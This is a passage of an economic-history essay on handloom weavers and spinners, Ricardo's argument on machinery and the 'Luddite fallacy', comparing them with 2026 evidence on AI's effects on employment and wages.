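Hand weavers kept asking for a legal minimum wage. In the 1830s John Maxwell proposed local boards of masters and weavers that would set minimum piece rates, so that one employer could not force the others to cut pay. John Fielden, an MP who owned cotton mills, also supported a minimum, but the Commons would not pass one.

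Ministers had long opposed this kind of law in principle. The Victorian Web quotes Lord Liverpool's earlier view that Parliament "ought not to interfere" in such cases. Opponents also argued that higher rates would make hand-woven cloth too expensive to sell and drive more work into factories or abroad. A royal commission took a similar view in 1841 and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

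The practical objection to a minimum wage was strong for plain cloth in the 1830s. Power looms could already weave it more cheaply, so a merchant who had to pay hand weavers more might have stopped employing them. The objection was weaker for patterned cloth that power looms could not yet make. A minimum wage would also have been easier to maintain in 1808, when there were almost no power looms, though so many people were entering the trade that it might still have left some weavers without work.

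Power-loom weavers eventually won standard rates without a law. Parliament had repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, so the weavers could organise openly. In 1853 weavers and employers at Blackburn agreed on a list of piece rates for the town's mills, and other towns had their own lists. Employers still won some disputes. At Preston that year, they locked out workers who wanted a 10 per cent rise, and the workers returned the next spring without it. But by 1892 a single list covered most of Lancashire's plain weaving, and women and men earned the same rate per piece.

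These weavers could bargain better than hand weavers had. They saw one another every day, and it was easier to check that a few large mills were paying the agreed rate than to check hundreds of putters-out. A strike also left a mill owner with expensive looms standing idle, whereas a merchant whose hand weavers stopped work owned little machinery and could send his yarn to another village.

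## What economists have argued from the weavers, from Ricardo to AI

In 1819 David Ricardo, a leading English economist who had just entered Parliament, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. The 1817 first edition of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* had not mentioned any harm to workers from machines. But in 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition, where he wrote that it was his duty to explain his change of mind. He now thought that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to them.

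### Ricardo's machine

Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who runs a farm and manufactures necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools, and uses the other £13,000 to pay wages. In an ordinary year his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. He spends £2,000 of this on himself, a 10 per cent profit on his capital, and has £13,000 left to pay the workers again.

One year he sets half of them to build a machine.

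| | Wages paid | Necessities produced | Value of machine built | Profit, which he spends | Left for next year's wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | £13,000 | £15,000 | – | £2,000 | £13,000 |
| While half the workers build it | £13,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 | £2,000 | £5,500 |
| Afterwards | £5,500 | £7,500 | – | £2,000 | £5,500 |

The capitalist still has £20,000: £7,000 in buildings and tools, a machine worth £7,500 and £5,500 for wages. He also still earns £2,000 a year. But the amount he can spend on wages has fallen by 58 per cent, and more than half his workers have lost their jobs.

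Ricardo said he had mistakenly assumed that a country's net income and gross income always rose together. Net income is what landlords and capitalists receive, while gross income is everything the country produces, including what the workers live on. In his example, net income stays at £2,000 while gross income falls from £15,000 to £7,500.

Although the capitalist in the example gains no extra money, Ricardo thought he had two reasons to build the machine. The first person to use a machine made large profits until others copied it. After that, the owner's £2,000 would still buy more than before, because goods were cheaper.

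The example also works only under special assumptions, and Freni and Salvadori, in *Ricardo on Machinery*, found two sets that are enough. In one, the machine produces something that other industries do not depend on. In the other, the machine is used in farming but does not change how people work the poorest land in use, whose costs set the price of food in Ricardo's theory. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), treated Ricardo's case as one of only two exceptions to the rule that machinery does not lower the general level of wages. The other was a machine that used up more of the goods workers consume than it produced. Ricardo had described a similar case, in which a farmer feeds horses with food that used to support fifty men.

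### What Ricardo did not claim

Ricardo argued only that machinery could reduce a country's gross produce, and that workers would suffer whenever it did. He therefore concluded that the workers' belief that machines often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He thought everybody would gain if a machine raised output enough to keep gross produce from falling.

Ricardo did not want the government to discourage machinery. If British owners could not use machines, he argued, they would take their capital abroad, and it would no longer employ anyone in Britain. He also admitted that he had made the machine in his example arrive suddenly to keep the example simple. In practice, he said, inventions came gradually, and owners mostly paid for them out of new savings rather than the money that already paid wages. Cheaper goods would let owners save more, so in time they would employ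 as many people as before.

Power looms fit this milder version better than the example. A mill tied up far more money in buildings and machinery than a putting-out merchant did, but cotton was growing quickly, and the factories took on more workers nearly every year. Hand weavers did badly because too many people were competing for weaving work, and later because mills undersold them. Both problems could occur without a fall in the total money available for wages.

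### Did the weavers change his mind?

Acemoglu and Johnson think they probably did. In 1817 John Barton published a pamphlet arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and wrote to Ricardo about it. Ricardo rejected the argument in a letter that May. Acemoglu and Johnson reason that events must have persuaded him, since he had already heard the theory and dismissed it. From 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, which heard how little many workers earned. Weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819. In August 1819 troops broke up a huge meeting for political reform in Manchester and killed several people, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

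This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found a particular moment when Ricardo changed his mind. His chapter mentions a clothier and a cotton manufacturer as other possible examples, but not handloom weavers or power looms. Several historians have noticed that his reasoning closely resembles Barton's, and he may simply have needed a few years to accept Barton's argument.

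If Ricardo did have the weavers in mind, they were an awkward example, because most of the fall in their pay by 1820 had other causes. He may have described one of those causes in the same chapter, where he wrote that when a war ends, discharged soldiers and sailors compete for other work and push down wages.

### The "Luddite fallacy"

The "Luddite fallacy" is economists' name for the belief that labour-saving machines must leave less work for people overall. Ricardo's earlier opinion, which he set out fairly before rejecting it, is still a good statement of why they think this belief is mistaken. Suppose machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people buy only twice as many. The trade then needs half as many workers, but the capital that employed the others still exists, and its owners will use it to make something else. Ricardo agreed with Adam Smith that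 people can eat only so much, but that their desire for better houses, clothes and furniture has no obvious limit.

The modern version adds that customers who pay less for stockings have money left to spend on other things, and that new technology creates kinds of work nobody had thought of. The record since 1820 supports this argument. Britain has mechanised almost all the work people did then, and most adults still have jobs.

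Each step depends on a condition, and cotton weaving met only some of them. The saving has to reach customers, and it did, because competition between mills made cloth much cheaper. Sales then have to grow at least as fast as output per worker, or the trade will need fewer people. British imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million lb a year in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s. This growth kept both hand weavers and factory weavers at work for a while, but after 1831 it was no longer enough, and total employment in cotton fell even as production grew.

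Customers also have to spend what they save on things that the displaced workers can make. Clothing was a small part of most families' spending, so cheaper cloth did not leave them with much more to spend. Many customers were also abroad. Cotton goods rose from 6 per cent of British exports by value to 42 per cent in the thirty years to 1814–16, so foreigners must have received a good deal of the benefit.

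Finally, the people who lose work have to be able to get the new jobs. Hand weavers mostly could not, because mills preferred women and teenagers and other trades kept newcomers out. The usual argument against the Luddites is about the total amount of work over a long period, so a weaver of fifty could accept it and still rightly expect the power loom to make him poorer.

### Why output can rise while wages fall

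Acemoglu and Johnson explain the weavers' case by the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the extra output from hiring one more worker, and it limits what the employer will pay. In a weaving shed where every loom already has a weaver, another weaver adds very little, however much cloth the shed produces.

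Economists often assume that the two rise together. If employers compete for workers and pay them their marginal product, then:

wage = labour's share of output × output per worker

In the Cobb–Douglas production function, the model economists use most often, labour's share of output is fixed, so doubling output per worker doubles the wage. But a machine that takes over workers' tasks can also reduce their share. In an imaginary mill, each worker produces 100s. worth of cloth a week, after paying for materials, and labour's share is 70 per cent, so the wage is 70s. A new machine doubles output to 200s. per worker but cuts labour's share to 30 per cent, so the wage falls to 60s.

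Wages can still rise if the cheaper product creates enough work elsewhere, as machine-spun yarn did for hand weavers in the 1790s. Acemoglu and Johnson think technology helps workers more when it creates new tasks for them. They find few such tasks in Britain before the railways of the 1830s, and say they became widespread after 1850, when industry needed many more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work.

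Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote. Unions were illegal until 1824, while employers in some districts agreed not to hire anyone who had left another mill. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages grew after 1850 partly because more men could vote and unions could bargain.

They also insist that none of this was inevitable, because people choose which technologies to develop. The history of weaving gives only limited support for this. The dandy loom was the kind of machine they might have wanted, since it made hand weavers more productive, but it did not stop their pay from falling. Working hours, the fencing of machinery and union rights were much easier to change, and Parliament eventually changed them.

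### Mokyr and the long run

Joel Mokyr, who stressed the importance of skilled mechanics in Britain's industrial growth, is more optimistic about machinery. But in a 2015 article that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he and his co-authors wrote that although labourers' wages did eventually rise with productivity, by many estimates this took longer than an average working life. They thought the problem with factories lay "not in the low quantity of work they offered" but in how bad the work was. They also read Ricardo as believing that higher productivity would lead to more saving and, eventually, more demand for labour, and Ricardo's chapter supports this reading.

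The two sides roughly agree about when workers' lives improved, but differ over why. If productivity eventually raises wages by itself, a government mainly needs to help people through the transition. If wages rose because of new tasks, votes and unions, a country that lacks them could wait much longer for higher wages. The British evidence cannot settle this, because productivity, the number of new tasks and workers' rights all grew in the later nineteenth century.

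### The hand spinners

Most of this argument has been about weavers, but hand spinners were a larger group and lost their work to machines earlier. Ben Schneider describes his 2026 study of them in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. He estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of Britain's population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand in 1770, and that nearly all were women or children. Between 1760 and 1830 machines raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold. In 1780 somebody published a booklet proposing a tax on the machines because they were replacing workers.

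There were no unemployment statistics, so Schneider collected more than 200 written sources that mention what work women could get. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), used more than 2,200 observations from them. The most useful come from the travel writer Arthur Young around 1770, from Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797, and from the parishes that answered a royal commission on the Poor Laws in 1834.

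Young found that women had work almost everywhere, and that they had spinning in more than half of the places he described. The commission received answers from 1,563 parishes in 1834. In 34 per cent of them women had little or irregular work, and in 14 per cent they had none. Some of the 34 per cent were also among the 19 per cent that reported seasonal work. Hand spinning had filled the months when farms did not need women, so its loss often left them with a few weeks of work at harvest and nothing in winter.

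Because Young might have visited more prosperous places than those the commission heard from, Schneider also compared just the places that appear in both sources. All of them had work for women around 1770, though in one it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

This matching makes the decline hard to dismiss, but it cannot show how much of the decline machines caused. In those sixty years farming also changed a great deal, the population grew, and the war ended. More than half of the matched places had no recorded spinning in 1770, so it would be useful to know whether women's work declined less there than in the spinning villages. The parish officers were also giving their opinions to an inquiry into poor relief, which they had to administer.

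Even if some of Schneider's percentages are too high, the evidence for a large loss of spinning work is persuasive. In 1851 textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and over half of those workers were men and boys, so the mills cannot have absorbed most of the women who used to spin.

His findings also weaken a common contrast between spinning and weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the Hammonds, who wrote in 1919 that growing trade soon absorbed the workers whom spinning machines displaced. That may be true of cotton districts, where a former spinner could learn to weave, but it was much less true of villages in the south and east that had spun wool and had no new industry nearby.

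### AI and jobs in 2026

In their April 2024 paper, Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that employers seemed to be using AI mainly to automate work. They wanted developers to build tools that gave people better information instead, and they feared that employers would use AI to watch workers more closely. By the second half of 2026, researchers had much better evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly did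 tasks in place of people. Where it mainly helped people with their work, employment was steady or growing, as Acemoglu and Johnson's theory would predict.

The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is smaller in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined data from one of those surveys for June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not clearly higher than in earlier summers, and had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not searching for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but did not change the conclusion.

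Both results could be right, because a graduate who cannot find a job as a programmer may take one in a shop instead, and so not count as unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, fits this explanation. For new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. People in them were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster.

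Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) found more encouraging evidence in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, a study of companies in 41 countries. Junior staff made up a smaller share of the workforce after a company adopted AI, mainly because the company employed more senior people rather than fewer juniors.

A widely reported estimate of 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs in the United States is less useful. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that it compares the actual number of jobs with a continuation of the pre-pandemic trend. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic could account for some of the gap.

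Researchers disagree about AI's effect on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of workers, not their basic pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found slower real wage growth in occupations exposed to AI but no detectable effect on employment. Their data cover whole occupations and end in 2025, so they could have missed job losses among the young, but this would not explain the different findings on pay.

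### Weavers, bootmakers and AI

Hand weaving kept attracting people for years while its pay collapsed. The American evidence mostly shows a shortage of openings for beginners, which is closer to what happened in Victorian bootmaking. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reprints the abstract of Hillary Vipond's study of English bootmaking, which uses census records from 1851 to 1911. As the trade mechanised, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Few bootmakers lost their work, and the craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

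The power loom's history is a reason not to take much comfort from AI's small effects so far. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that in October 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear sign of AI in employment figures. A study of weavers' jobs four years after Horrocks's patent would have found no sign of the power loom either. Power looms wove little of Britain's cotton cloth for almost twenty years after the patent, and then nearly all of it within another twenty-five.

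AI could also spread faster, since a company can start using new software without putting up a building or installing an engine. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, with sudden shifts in particular jobs. He doubts there will be lasting mass unemployment, but expects falling wages and costly moves for many of the people affected.

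AI differs from the power loom most in how many kinds of work it can do. A power loom could only weave plain cloth, so a weaver's children could do almost any other job without competing with it. AI can write, program, translate and analyse, and the same system may be able to learn the new tasks that are supposed to replace the old ones. Ricardo considered the extreme case in a letter of June 1821, writing that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor". The standard argument against the Luddites would then fail, because it depends on people remaining better or cheaper than machines at something.

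Workers in most rich countries today have legal rights that the weavers lacked, including the rights to vote, join a union and strike. But the weavers' experience suggests that legal rights are not enough to protect pay. Hand weavers, whom merchants could easily replace, could not keep their pay from falling even after unions became legal. Power-loom weavers, who could stop an expensive mill, did much better. An office worker whose employer can give the same task to software may be closer to the hand weaver's position.

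Welfare is also more generous now. Parish allowances helped weavers to keep weaving, whereas modern unemployment insurance supports people while they look for better work. But in the United States it generally requires having had a job, so it does little for a graduate who cannot find a first one. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Plentiful jobs would also help workers bargain, because employers competing for them must offer more.

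### People who call themselves Luddites

For most of the twentieth century "Luddite" was an insult for someone who disliked or could not use new technology. Some people have since adopted the name for themselves. In 1995 the American writer Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a computer on stage in New York to promote a book about the Luddites. In the early 2020s teenagers in Brooklyn who had given up their smartphones formed a Luddite Club. Both took the name to mean rejecting or avoiding a technology.

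In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant argues that the Luddites opposed employers who used technology to cut pay and take away workers' independence, rather than technology as such. He compares those employers with companies such as Uber and Amazon, and thinks that workers who resist these companies are right to call themselves Luddites.

Merchant's reading suits the Nottinghamshire knitters better than the croppers or the crowd at Westhoughton, who wanted the machines gone.

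Defenders of new technology still use "Luddite" as a criticism. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has given mock "Luddite Awards" to people and governments it accuses of holding back innovation, including people who warned that AI could destroy humanity. It argues that living standards depend on productivity, so slowing new technology eventually makes nearly everyone poorer.

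Ricardo's similar reason for not discouraging machinery is a strong objection to banning a machine in one town or country while competitors keep using it. It is a weaker answer to Merchant, who mainly cares about who controls a technology and who gains from it. The Lancashire weavers who won standard piece rates later in the nineteenth century kept working on power looms and bargained with the mills over their pay.
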